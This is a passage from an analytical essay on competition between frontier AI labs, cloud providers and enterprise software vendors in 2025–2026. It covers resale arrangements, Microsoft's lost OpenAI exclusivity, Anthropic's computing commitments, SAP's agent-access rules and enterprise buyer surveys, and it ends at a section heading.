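Korinek and Vipra describe two forces that could keep a few labs ahead. The cost of training the best models has been rising quickly, so a market of a given size can support fewer of them. A lab with better models can also use them to build the next generation faster, which might extend its lead.

There is some evidence of the first. The number of developers with closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number with open models rose to 75. But individual labs' leads have been short. By November 2024, 16 labs had beaten the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. At that time, the top model in a popular ranking based on users' blind preferences would have beaten the second in only about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. The changes at the top of OpenRouter in 2025 fit the same pattern.

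Suppose three labs take turns in first place and everyone else is a year behind. A vendor with access to all three can still push each of them for a better price, because the other two are excellent fallbacks. To keep 70 out of 100, a single lab would need a lead over the other two that lasts longer than the vendor's contract. The feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe could produce such a lead, and it's probably the strongest reason to doubt that 2025's turnover will continue.

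#### Learning from use

A lab that sees how people use its model can find and fix the model's failures, which attracts more users. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Korinek and Vipra think user data isn't the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that this feedback loop can even favour the firm that is behind, if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last. Azoulay and colleagues think it's too early to say how large the effect is.

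Business deployment weakens the effect further, since Anthropic may not use Copilot customers' data for its own purposes and usually can't see Bedrock's traffic. A lab learns more from customers it serves directly who agree to share their data, which gives labs a reason to want direct customers apart from any difference in margins.

#### Agents that replace applications

Today the bank's employee opens Outlook and asks Copilot for help. If a lab's agent could do the whole job, reading the complaint, checking the policy and sending the reply, she might hardly open Outlook. The vendor would then benefit much less from its menus and screens, and from having users who already know how to use them.

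The vendor would still have the records and the system of permissions, and the agent would need access to both. How much the vendor could charge would depend on whether the bank could move its records elsewhere or insist that the vendor let the agent in. In Teece's terms, the agent makes some of the vendor's specialised assets worthless and others more important. I expect the records to hold their value for longer than the screens, but the applications market is so new that there isn't much data to test this.

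#### One profit margin instead of two

When two companies with market power each add a margin to the same product, the price can end up so high that together they earn less than they would at a lower price. Korinek and Vipra list avoiding this among the benefits of vertical integration, in which one company owns successive steps in the supply chain.

Suppose an AI product sells 100 − P units at a price of P, running the model costs 20 per unit, and the application costs nothing to provide.

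A company that owns both the model and the application earns a profit of (P − 20) × (100 − P) at price P. Its best price is 60, at which it sells 40 units and makes 1,600.

If the company is split into a lab and a vendor, the lab charges the vendor a wholesale price and the vendor adds its own margin. The lab's best wholesale price is 60, since a higher price would lose too many sales and a lower one would earn too little on each. The vendor's best price to customers is then 80, at which it sells 20 units. The lab makes 40 × 20 = 800 and the vendor makes 20 × 20 = 400.

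| | One company | Separate lab and vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | 60 | 80 |
| Units sold | 40 | 20 |
| Total profit | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Integration benefits everyone in this case, including customers. A lab that built its own application could undercut the vendor and still make more money. The same goes for a vendor that trained its own model, so the argument favours integrated companies such as Google more than labs as such.

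Separate companies can also get most of the benefit through a better contract. If the lab charged 20 per unit plus a fixed annual fee, the vendor would choose a price of 60 on its own, and the two could bargain over how to divide the 1,600. Competition between vendors would also shrink the second margin. The problem mostly doesn't arise in cloud marketplaces if the contract already fixes the customer's price, so it's more relevant to software vendors that set their own prices.

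Integration also has drawbacks. Korinek and Vipra warn that an integrated company may cut rivals off from a model or distribution channel they need, which would reduce competition and could raise prices again. Exclusive deals between labs and cloud providers raise a similar concern. A more immediate problem for the lab is that the vendors it starts competing with are often its customers, and they may respond by sending more of their requests to another lab or training their own models.

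## Cloud providers as sellers, suppliers and owners

Amazon sells Claude to businesses, rents Anthropic the computers that run it, owns part of Anthropic, and offers a rival family of models called Nova. Google does the same, with Gemini in place of Nova, and Microsoft has a similar mix of ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties give cloud providers several ways to profit from a lab's success and to put pressure on it.

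### How a cloud sells another company's model

Suppose the British bank decides to build its own assistant on Claude. If it buys directly from Anthropic, its lawyers must agree a contract, its security team must assess a new supplier, and its accounts department must set up another payee. If it already runs its systems on AWS, it has done most of this. Its programmers can switch on Claude in Bedrock and use the same access controls that protect the bank's databases, and the charge appears on the next AWS bill.

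When OpenAI's models went on general sale through AWS in June 2026, OpenAI said that one of the biggest barriers to adoption was getting a model through a company's existing security, purchasing and billing procedures.

Large customers also often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider, usually in return for a discount, and the providers let them count spending on AI models towards the total. AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) says that OpenAI's models cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI and that usage counts towards existing commitments. Oracle, a smaller cloud provider, lets customers spend eligible credits on the same models, according to OpenAI (2026).

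Suppose the bank has promised to spend $10 million with AWS this year but is on course to spend only $8 million. It also wants to buy $2 million of Claude usage.

| | Buys Claude from Anthropic | Buys Claude through AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AWS services | $8 million | $8 million |
| Claude | $2 million | $2 million |
| Shortfall the bank still owes AWS | $2 million | None |
| Total | $12 million | $10 million |

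Claude has the same price in both columns, but buying it through AWS costs the bank nothing extra. The advantage disappears if the bank would have met its commitment anyway, although a bank that expects to buy a lot of AI can commit to spending more next time and ask for a bigger discount.

AWS collects $10 million in either case, but in the second it has to share $2 million with Anthropic. It presumably accepts this because a customer with $2 million unspent would commit to spending less next year.

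The labs want access to these budgets. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, points out that the clouds have loyal customers who have already committed large sums (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*). Haranas also quotes the head of Tredence, a consultancy that works with OpenAI, who expects developers to want several models at once and the clouds to provide the software that chooses between them.

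Cloud marketplaces also sell the labs' finished products. Since November 2026, AWS customers have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's assistant for businesses, and get the same features at the same time as OpenAI's direct customers. AWS may do little more than handle the billing for these sales.

### How much of Anthropic's revenue comes through the clouds

Anthropic has published the best figures on this. In the table, the 2023 and 2026 shares come from EconoTimes, the 2024 and 2025 shares from 龙, and the revenue from Rijo. The last two columns are the shares multiplied by the revenue.

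| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share through cloud marketplaces | Through the clouds | By other routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million | $36 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $124 million | $262 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 47% | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion | $8.5 billion |

The clouds' share of Anthropic's sales more than quadrupled in two years, then barely rose between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue in that half-year was about three and a half times its revenue in all of 2025, and sales by other routes grew nearly as fast as sales through the clouds. The 2025 share covers only Amazon and Google. If the 2026 share includes Microsoft, Amazon and Google's combined share may have fallen.

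Even if half of Anthropic's sales go through the clouds, the clouds may not be bringing in half its business. A company might choose Claude first and then buy it through AWS because the paperwork is easier, in which case AWS supplied convenience and perhaps a budget, but not the demand. To tell how much demand the clouds create, one would need to know how many of these customers would otherwise have bought directly, and nobody seems to have published an estimate.

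The other half of revenue presumably includes sales to software vendors that build Claude into their own products, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's direct relationships with deployers either. The shares also don't show who runs the model, which differs between Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic keeps less of each dollar from marketplace sales than from direct sales because the clouds take a cut, which was about 16 cents per dollar in 2025 and has probably been higher since.

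OpenAI doesn't publish a comparable series. But the $20 billion gap between its two annualised revenue figures for September 2026 implies that partners made at least 29% of its sales. Until this year, most of those sales could only have gone through Microsoft.

### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

Amazon and Google each have four roles in Anthropic's business.

| Role | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
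| Investor | $18 billion by June 2026 | Existing stake, plus an option on $10 billion of shares at the listing price |
| Computing supplier | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | Part of the $269 billion or more that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Reseller | Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS | Google Cloud |
| Rival | Nova models | Gemini models |

According to EconoTimes, Amazon's $18 billion consists of $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), bought between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, bought in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon can invest another $15 billion under the same arrangement.

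In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and in the same deal Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS computing over ten years, according to a summary by the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic has promised Amazon about $6 for every dollar Amazon had invested by June. This ratio isn't a rate of return, because Amazon has to build and power data centres to earn that money.

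Microsoft made a similar but smaller deal in November 2025, when it committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

These stakes have been very profitable on paper. Rijo reports that in one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than it earned from advertising. But paper values are uncertain. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Amazon's and Anthropic's filings and found that the companies' valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

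The cloud providers' stakes give them little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the holders of its non-voting Class N shares are mainly strategic business partners. Google's option is for shares of this class. Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. A cloud provider can influence Anthropic more through its contracts than through its shares.

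Anthropic's draft filing reportedly acknowledged this risk, warning that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing. What cloud providers see of its prices and terms could also influence how much computing they allocate to it and how hard they promote its products. For example, a provider that knows what a large bank pays for Claude could offer the bank its own model for slightly less. The filing describes this as a risk and doesn't accuse any provider of doing it. It also presents the partnerships as an advantage, because they reach customers on a scale that Anthropic thinks would be hard to match alone.

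Anthropic's long-term suppliers haven't kept up with its needs. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), it buys short-term computing, which costs more and made up half of its third-quarter bill, when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. In a November survey by Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, as Patience reports. Some of those limits are pricing decisions, so the survey probably overstates the shortage of computing. It also isn't evidence that any cloud provider held capacity back, since Anthropic's sales grew faster than anyone could build data centres.

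Outsiders can't easily check these relationships. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their 2026 filings. Those four include Amazon's but not Google's or Microsoft's.

### How Microsoft lost its exclusive hold on OpenAI

Microsoft once came closer than any other company to full control of a frontier lab's distribution, through its partnership with OpenAI. It gave up that control in stages, according to both companies' announcements.

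- **July 2019.** Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, as OpenAI (2019) announced. On sales the wording was weaker: Microsoft (2019) called itself the "preferred partner" for commercialising OpenAI's technology.
- **January 2023.** Microsoft had invested again in 2021 and now committed billions more. Azure would run all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, according to Microsoft (2023).
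- **January 2025.** OpenAI gained permission to build extra computing capacity, mainly for research and training, and Microsoft kept the right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI's API stayed exclusive to Azure, under a contract that Microsoft (2025) said would run to 2030.
- **October 2025.** Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's stake was now about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The API would stay exclusive to Azure until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, but OpenAI could offer its other products on any cloud, according to OpenAI (2025).
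- **February 2026.** Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it at the start and the rest if OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, and AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents, as OpenAI (2026) announced.
- **April 2026.** Microsoft's exclusivity ended. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same statement on 27 April, which allows OpenAI to sell all its products through any cloud.

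The February deal had already strained Microsoft's exclusivity. OpenAI and Amazon planned to build a service on Bedrock that lets agents remember earlier work and use a customer's tools. Under the October terms, OpenAI could offer such a service outside Azure only if it didn't count as an API product. The distinction between an API and a service built around one is not very clear, but it stopped mattering two months after the February deal.

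In return, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Its rights cover the weights, according to the October announcement. Azure remains OpenAI's primary cloud, and new products normally appear there first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes this as Microsoft's compensation for losing exclusivity.

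Taken literally, this means that when a business spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft keeps the whole $100 and pays to run the model. When the business buys $100 of Claude through a marketplace, Anthropic gets most of it. Futurum's estimate that OpenAI records about $20 of every $100 its cloud partners sell doesn't fit the April terms well. It may reflect the older agreement or deals with other partners.

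OpenAI quickly used its new freedom. Its models appeared on Bedrock in preview the day after the April announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), and went on general sale there on 1 June. The Oracle deal followed on 10 June. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026) reports that on 21 October OpenAI announced its models were coming to Google Cloud, at first in an invitation-only preview that approved customers can use for development and testing but not in live products. In late November Kapase was still describing the Google arrangement as a few pilots.

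### The case that the clouds are absorbing frontier AI

Computing capacity is the best argument for the cloud providers. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had $54.6 billion of hosting and computing commitments that it couldn't cancel, 龙 reports. Its amended filing in November 2026 listed about $895 billion, according to Patience. The increase is very large, even though the two figures may not cover quite the same things and $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or allow one side to withdraw, by Cape Fear Advisors' count.

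Patience writes that Anthropic must pay its computing suppliers about $70 billion over the next 12 months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If its sales stopped growing, those payments would slightly exceed its revenue for the year.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises the mismatch between a lab's fixed computing commitments and its customers' freedom to leave. The lab bears the risk of losing those customers. Suppose a lab has sales of $100, has promised $50 to a cloud provider, and spends $40 on everything else, leaving a profit of $10. If it loses a fifth of its sales, it makes a loss of $10, while the cloud provider still collects $50. If the lab instead paid for computing as it went, at half of sales, its computing bill would fall to $40 and it would break even.

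The contracts also tie the labs to the clouds' own chips. Anthropic's deal with Amazon covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and OpenAI has promised to use about 2 gigawatts. (Data-centre capacity is usually measured by the electricity it draws, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Software optimised for one kind of chip generally needs a lot of work to run well on another, so Trainium is becoming a specialised complementary asset in Teece's sense.

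Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior's *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). In the next three months it recorded $10 billion, nearly 11% of all its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). That was the first full quarter after Microsoft lost the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and the figure was about two-thirds above the previous year's quarterly average. Losing exclusivity doesn't seem to have cost Microsoft much, probably because it earns more from renting computers to OpenAI. Microsoft doesn't disclose its profit on this business.

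The clouds are also building their own models. Google is the only one of the three with a long record at the frontier, and Google Cloud now sells Gemini 4 Argon for software engineering, legal and financial work, and cyber defence. Microsoft announced in-house frontier models in June 2026 (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). It also has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so it can develop its own models for several years without having to rely on its own.

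### The case that the clouds are interchangeable outlets

OpenAI's history with Microsoft is the best evidence on the other side. Microsoft invested early, owned more than a quarter of the company, and held exclusive rights to sell its API. Yet a rival was selling OpenAI's models within a day of the rules changing. A lab with models that customers want can apparently get out of even a very restrictive distribution deal, though OpenAI had to give something up.

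The large cloud providers now offer much the same models. Claude is on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and OpenAI's models are on Azure, AWS and Oracle and are coming to Google Cloud. A provider that offers the same model at the same price as its competitors has to attract customers with its other services.

Cloud providers still depend on the labs, even though they have their own models. Amazon sells its Nova models but has agreed to invest up to $33 billion in Anthropic and up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Its motives surely include the computing contracts that came with those investments, and perhaps the hope of a profit on the shares. But Amazon would have less reason to invest so much in two competitors if it expected Nova to satisfy its customers. Microsoft is only now adding its own models to Copilot, which already offers Claude and GPT.

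Cloud providers also depend on the labs. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue relies on OpenAI, according to an estimate in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Prior reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. If a lab can't pay for the capacity it has promised to buy, its cloud provider is left with unused data centre capacity and a bad debt. A provider's threat to cut off a big lab's computing is therefore less credible than the size of the contracts suggests.

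Anthropic isn't short of money, either. By June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, infers that it has used very little of its investors' cash. Because it raised much of that money recently, the balance reflects investors' enthusiasm more than thrift, but it could pay for nearly two years of computing at the rate now due.

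The three big clouds also don't control all the capacity. Anthropic owes them at least $269 billion, about 30% of the $895 billion total, and some of the rest may end up in their data centres. Patience still thinks the big clouds own most of Anthropic's capacity, and so have considerable influence over its costs and over prices for everyone who builds on Claude. The other suppliers include SpaceX, the chip designer Broadcom, and several smaller companies, some of which look unreliable. Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline, and up to $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale hasn't found.

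Cloud providers seem fairly interchangeable as sellers of AI models but much less so as suppliers of computing capacity. OpenAI needed a day to appear on Bedrock, whereas a new data centre takes years to plan and build. Customers' committed budgets give each cloud some leverage over them, but its leverage over a lab comes mostly from supplying computing capacity and will weaken if capacity becomes plentiful.

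Anthropic's computing contracts with SpaceX cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, nearly as much per quarter as its entire computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first contract and March for the second. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the contracts could end before the replacement capacity is ready. If they did, Anthropic would have to ask Amazon, Google and Microsoft for more computing at short notice, while competing with all three for customers.

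## Software vendors and labs competing for business customers

Software vendors compete with the labs over the finished product, whereas cloud providers compete with them mainly over the sale of models. The British bank's complaints team could draft its replies in Microsoft's Copilot, a Salesforce customer-service system, ChatGPT or Claude, and whichever company supplies that product has the customer relationship.

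### How vendors use other companies' models

A vendor can put a lab's model inside its software, or make its software available inside a lab's assistant. The big vendors increasingly do both.

Copilot is the obvious example of a vendor's product that uses a lab's model. SAP, whose software handles finance, purchasing and supply chains for large companies, has a similar assistant called Joule. Joule Studio, which customers use to build their own SAP agents, offers more than 70 models, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026). SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it shouldn't, so they care about a model's origin as well as its quality.

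SAP also has its own model, SAP-RPT-2.0, for tables of business data. Unlike a language model, which predicts the next piece of text, it predicts values in rows and columns, such as which invoices customers will probably pay late. SAP doesn't need a frontier lab for this sort of work.

Microsoft has made it especially easy to swap one lab's model for another. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that 90% of Copilot queries in the quarter to September 2026 used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task to balance quality, speed and cost. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that this makes models compete for every prompt. A lab can therefore lose Copilot queries even if no customer decides to stop using its models.

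Replacing an AI model gets harder as the job gets more specialised. SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said that tuning a use of AI for the best results inevitably brings some lock-in, while fairly generic uses stay easy to move (Tredger, 2026, *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI*). A vendor could probably replace the model that drafts emails overnight, but would need much longer to replace the one behind an agent that engineers had spent months adapting to insurance claims.

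Salesforce, which sells customer-tracking software for sales and service teams, is the clearest example of a vendor integrating with the labs' products. On 2 December 2026 it launched ChatGPTforce, a plugin that lets ChatGPT use a company's Salesforce data, after similar integrations with Claude and Copilot (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Salesforce says the customer's existing permissions and workflows still apply.

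With the plugin, a salesperson can plan a meeting and update the sales records by talking to ChatGPT, and may not open Salesforce all day. Salesforce still keeps the records, but the salesperson deals with OpenAI's product day to day.

### Who controls access to the customer's data

An agent that settles a complaint has to look up the customer, check what they paid and perhaps issue a refund. The records are usually stored in software vendors' systems. They belong to the business using the software, but the vendor decides which programs can reach them and on what terms. In April and May 2026, several vendors published rules for outside agents.

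| Vendor | What an outside agent can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Read data and run workflows directly | The customer needn't use Salesforce's own AI |
| ServiceNow, which sells software for IT support and other internal requests | Run workflows and approvals directly | ServiceNow charges for each action |
| Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems | Query Datadog's products | Up to 5,000 requests a day or 50,000 a month, with exceptions |
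| SAP | Send a request to a Joule agent, or use a paid gateway | SAP bars agents from its APIs outside the routes it endorses |

PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* (2026) is the source for the Datadog limits and ServiceNow's charges, and most of the rest comes from the technology news site Techzine (2026). Techzine calls both Salesforce and ServiceNow open. ServiceNow is open in the technical sense, and Anthropic's Claude was its launch partner, but a JPMorgan analyst described its charge as effectively a tax on using outside agents with data the customer already stores there. The chief executive of Workday, which makes human-resources and finance software, has also said that charging for agents' access offers considerable financial upside.

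The charges make sense given how vendors have always been paid. They sell seats, meaning a licence for each employee who uses the software, and agents don't need seats. Suppose the bank has 1,000 service staff with licences at $100 a month, so the vendor earns $100,000. If agents take over enough work for the bank to cancel 400 licences, the vendor loses $40,000 a month. If those agents carry out 2 million actions a month in the vendor's system, a charge of 2 cents per action replaces the lost income exactly. (These are made-up numbers.)

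#### SAP's rules

SAP's policy, published on 27 April 2026, forbids outside AI systems from planning and carrying out their own sequences of calls to SAP's APIs, except through a route SAP has approved. It also restricts large-scale copying of data out of SAP and workarounds such as proxies.

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot for Finance looking up a figure in a company's SAP ledger:

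1. Copilot's model works out what it needs to ask.
2. Copilot sends the question to a Joule agent using A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard for passing requests between agents.
3. Joule's model interprets the question and decides which SAP functions to use.
4. Joule fetches the figure and sends it back.

Because two models now interpret the request, the customer pays for inference twice and waits longer. The second model can also misinterpret the request. If each model misinterpreted 2% of requests, a direct connection would fail about 200 times in 10,000 and the route through Joule about 396 times. However, Joule may well make fewer mistakes than an outside agent because it can use SAP's own map of how a company's data fits together.

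SAP also has a gateway based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Techzine reports that SAP charges for each call and that the gateway leaves out the business context that makes Joule useful.

SAP says it needs rules because many customers share its platform. Its policy overview, SAP (2026), describes AI agents overloading APIs with traffic and attackers targeting the software that AI systems depend on. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't explain why requests have to go through Joule in particular. Datadog limits traffic directly, and a vendor can check an agent's identity without sending its requests through a second model.

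By October, Herzig was describing SAP's strategy as open, with full interoperability through its agent gateway. That is compatible with the policy, since an outside agent can reach SAP's data if it uses the gateway. The more important question is what SAP will charge. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, has said customers won't pay to access their own data. But SAP made Joule Studio and A2A traffic free only until 31 December 2026 and, when Forrester wrote in May, hadn't said what they would cost after that.

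SAP has charged for indirect access before. In 2017 a British judge ruled that the drinks company Diageo owed it more than £54 million because people using Salesforce had reached SAP data without the right licences.

Forrester thinks the policy is a mistake because companies that close their platforms successfully, such as Apple with the iPhone, do so when they have the best product, and it argues that SAP is behind in AI. Evidence for this includes a survey by the German-speaking SAP user group DSAG, which found that 3% of SAP customers used Joule in live operations. Techzine contrasts this with the 77% of "AI-active" SAP customers who used Copilot, but the two percentages describe different groups of customers. SAP points out that fewer than 100 organisations took part.

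Vendors that restrict access can also grant it to chosen partners. In 2025 Slack, the messaging service that Salesforce owns, stopped rival models from using its customers' message history, citing privacy, while Slack's own AI kept reading it. On 23 June 2026 Slack and Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which brings Claude into Slack, according to *Salesforce Locked Slack for Privacy, Then Opened It for a Partner* in the newsletter techtrenches.dev. Whatever Salesforce's motives were in 2025, the restriction gave it something to bargain with in 2026.

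### What the vendors earn

The four vendors are all growing, and none of them reports clearly how much of its revenue comes from AI.

| Vendor | Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth in a year | Latest AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2026 | $92.3 billion | 19% | More than 20 million paid Copilot seats (April) |
| Salesforce | October 2026 | $11.6 billion | 13% | About $3.9 billion a year from Agentforce and Data 360 (earlier figure) |
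| SAP | September 2026 | €10.3 billion | 13% | None comparable |
| ServiceNow | September 2026 | $4.1 billion | 20.5% | Target of $1.7 billion in new annual AI contracts in 2026 |

The company results are from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, Wheatley, EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026).

Microsoft's 20 million seats were up from 15 million three months earlier, according to Forrester. In October, Microsoft didn't give a new total, but said that daily Copilot users had grown nearly 50% in a quarter and that the number of customers with over 50,000 seats was more than eight times what it had been a year earlier. These growth rates are impressive but hard to interpret without the totals.

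Microsoft's overall growth is also a poor guide to demand for AI in office software. It includes Azure, which grew 48%, partly because Microsoft rents computing to the labs. Revenue from Microsoft 365 for businesses, which includes Copilot, grew 17%.

Salesforce's $3.9 billion combines Agentforce, its platform for building agents, with Data 360, which brings a company's customer data together. The figure, reported in EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), equals roughly 8% of Salesforce's current annual revenue. EconoTimes also reports that Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period. A "task" could be anything from sorting a message to resolving a complaint.

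Very little of Salesforce's revenue seems to have reached the labs. Salesforce (2025) reported that Agentforce had used 3.2 trillion tokens in total by the end of October 2025. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that usage would have cost about $16 million, or less than 0.2% of Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ending that month. Usage has grown since, but the calculation shows how a vendor can sell a lot of AI while paying its suppliers little.

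The labs are nevertheless growing much faster. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than that of Salesforce and ServiceNow combined. It had risen by $5.4 billion in three months, about four times what Salesforce added in a year.

Anthropic made a small operating loss in the quarter, while Salesforce made a net profit of $2.0 billion and Microsoft's operating profit was half its revenue, though much of that profit comes from products that predate generative AI.

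### How the labs sell to businesses

Anthropic's revenue comes mostly from usage fees paid by businesses, with subscriptions presumably making up most of the rest.

Coding agents suit usage fees. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can read a company's code, change it, run the tests and try again until they pass, which uses far more tokens than answering a question. A lab that charges by usage earns more as its agents do more work, while a vendor that charges per seat earns the same however much each employee uses the software.

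Customers don't necessarily like usage-based charges. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's move to them for large companies was already straining those companies' AI budgets in May. Vendors are adopting them anyway. On 1 December 2026, Microsoft turned on usage charges by default for Copilot Business, its version for smaller companies, with an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits per user per month. Microsoft resellers can set the limit to zero.

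#### Platforms for managing agents

A company with hundreds of agents needs to know which ones exist, what they are allowed to access and what they have done. Products for this include OpenAI's Frontier platform, Microsoft's Agent 365, SAP's AI Agent Hub and ServiceNow's AI Control Tower. SAP's hub lists both its own agents and those of other companies.

These products compete more directly than the companies' other products, because a customer would probably prefer one register of agents to four. Vendors start with an advantage because they already manage employees' permissions. OpenAI has an advantage with customers whose most capable agents come from OpenAI. The company that keeps the register will also find it easier to promote its own agents.

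#### Engineers for hire

Many businesses can't turn a model into a working process on their own, so OpenAI and Anthropic set up billion-dollar ventures to place engineers with customers. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Deployment Company, and Anthropic's is a partnership with private-equity firms. Engineers in this role typically connect a model to the customer's systems, test it on real cases and redesign the work around it.

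Private-equity firms are useful partners for labs because each one owns many companies. A lab that persuades one firm may gain access to dozens of potential customers, and the firm already wants those companies to cut costs.

The services business is unlikely to be very profitable, because it can grow only by hiring more engineers. The lab benefits more from the tokens the customer buys afterwards and from the tailoring, which makes it harder for the customer to switch to another model. The engineers also learn how the customer works, knowledge that consultancies and vendors used to have to themselves.

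Microsoft has responded with its own division of this kind, Frontier Co., and put $2.5 billion into it. The division is unrelated to OpenAI's Frontier platform.

### What large companies choose

The most detailed survey comes from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), published in January, reports responses from 100 senior managers at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

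- 65% preferred an established vendor's product when one was available. They cited trust, integration with the systems they already had, and simpler purchasing.
- Microsoft 365 Copilot was the leading workplace chat product, although ChatGPT had narrowed the gap.
- GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, was the leading coding product.
- 78% used OpenAI's models in live operations and 44% used Anthropic's, either directly or through a cloud provider.
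- 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier.

a16z has invested in OpenAI, which is a reason to be cautious about the finding that OpenAI leads. As a venture-capital firm it also makes money when start-ups beat established companies, so the findings in favour of Microsoft go against its interests and are more credible for that reason.

The sample is the bigger problem, because a research company picked the managers from its own database and all of them worked at firms already using AI. Even with a random sample of 100, the 65% could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction. The survey also deliberately left out AI coding start-ups, which buy a lot of tokens.

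The data provider Yipit tracks which AI suppliers about 1,000 medium and large companies use. a16z published Yipit's figures alongside its own, and they are a partial check on a16z's results. About 85% of the companies used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. These shares are higher than a16z's, but the suppliers rank in the same order. Neither set of figures measures how much each company used its suppliers.

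Companies in an a16z survey paid an average of about $7 million a year for language models and nearly $6 million for AI applications. OpenAI received about 56% of the spending on models, though that share is almost certainly out of date because Anthropic has grown so fast since January. The survey offers one of the few direct comparisons of what labs and application companies receive, but it understates the labs' income because application companies pass some of theirs on to labs.

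Two other results weaken the argument that buyers will stay with established vendors. About 80% of the companies were comfortable getting models directly from a lab, up from 40% in March 2024, so incumbents are no longer the only suppliers that buyers trust. In an earlier a16z survey, Microsoft Copilot's net promoter score fell by 48 points among software developers once they had tried Cursor, a coding tool from a start-up. The score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who wouldn't recommend it, so it runs from −100 to 100. Some of the 65% may prefer established products partly because they haven't used the alternatives.

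### The fall in software shares

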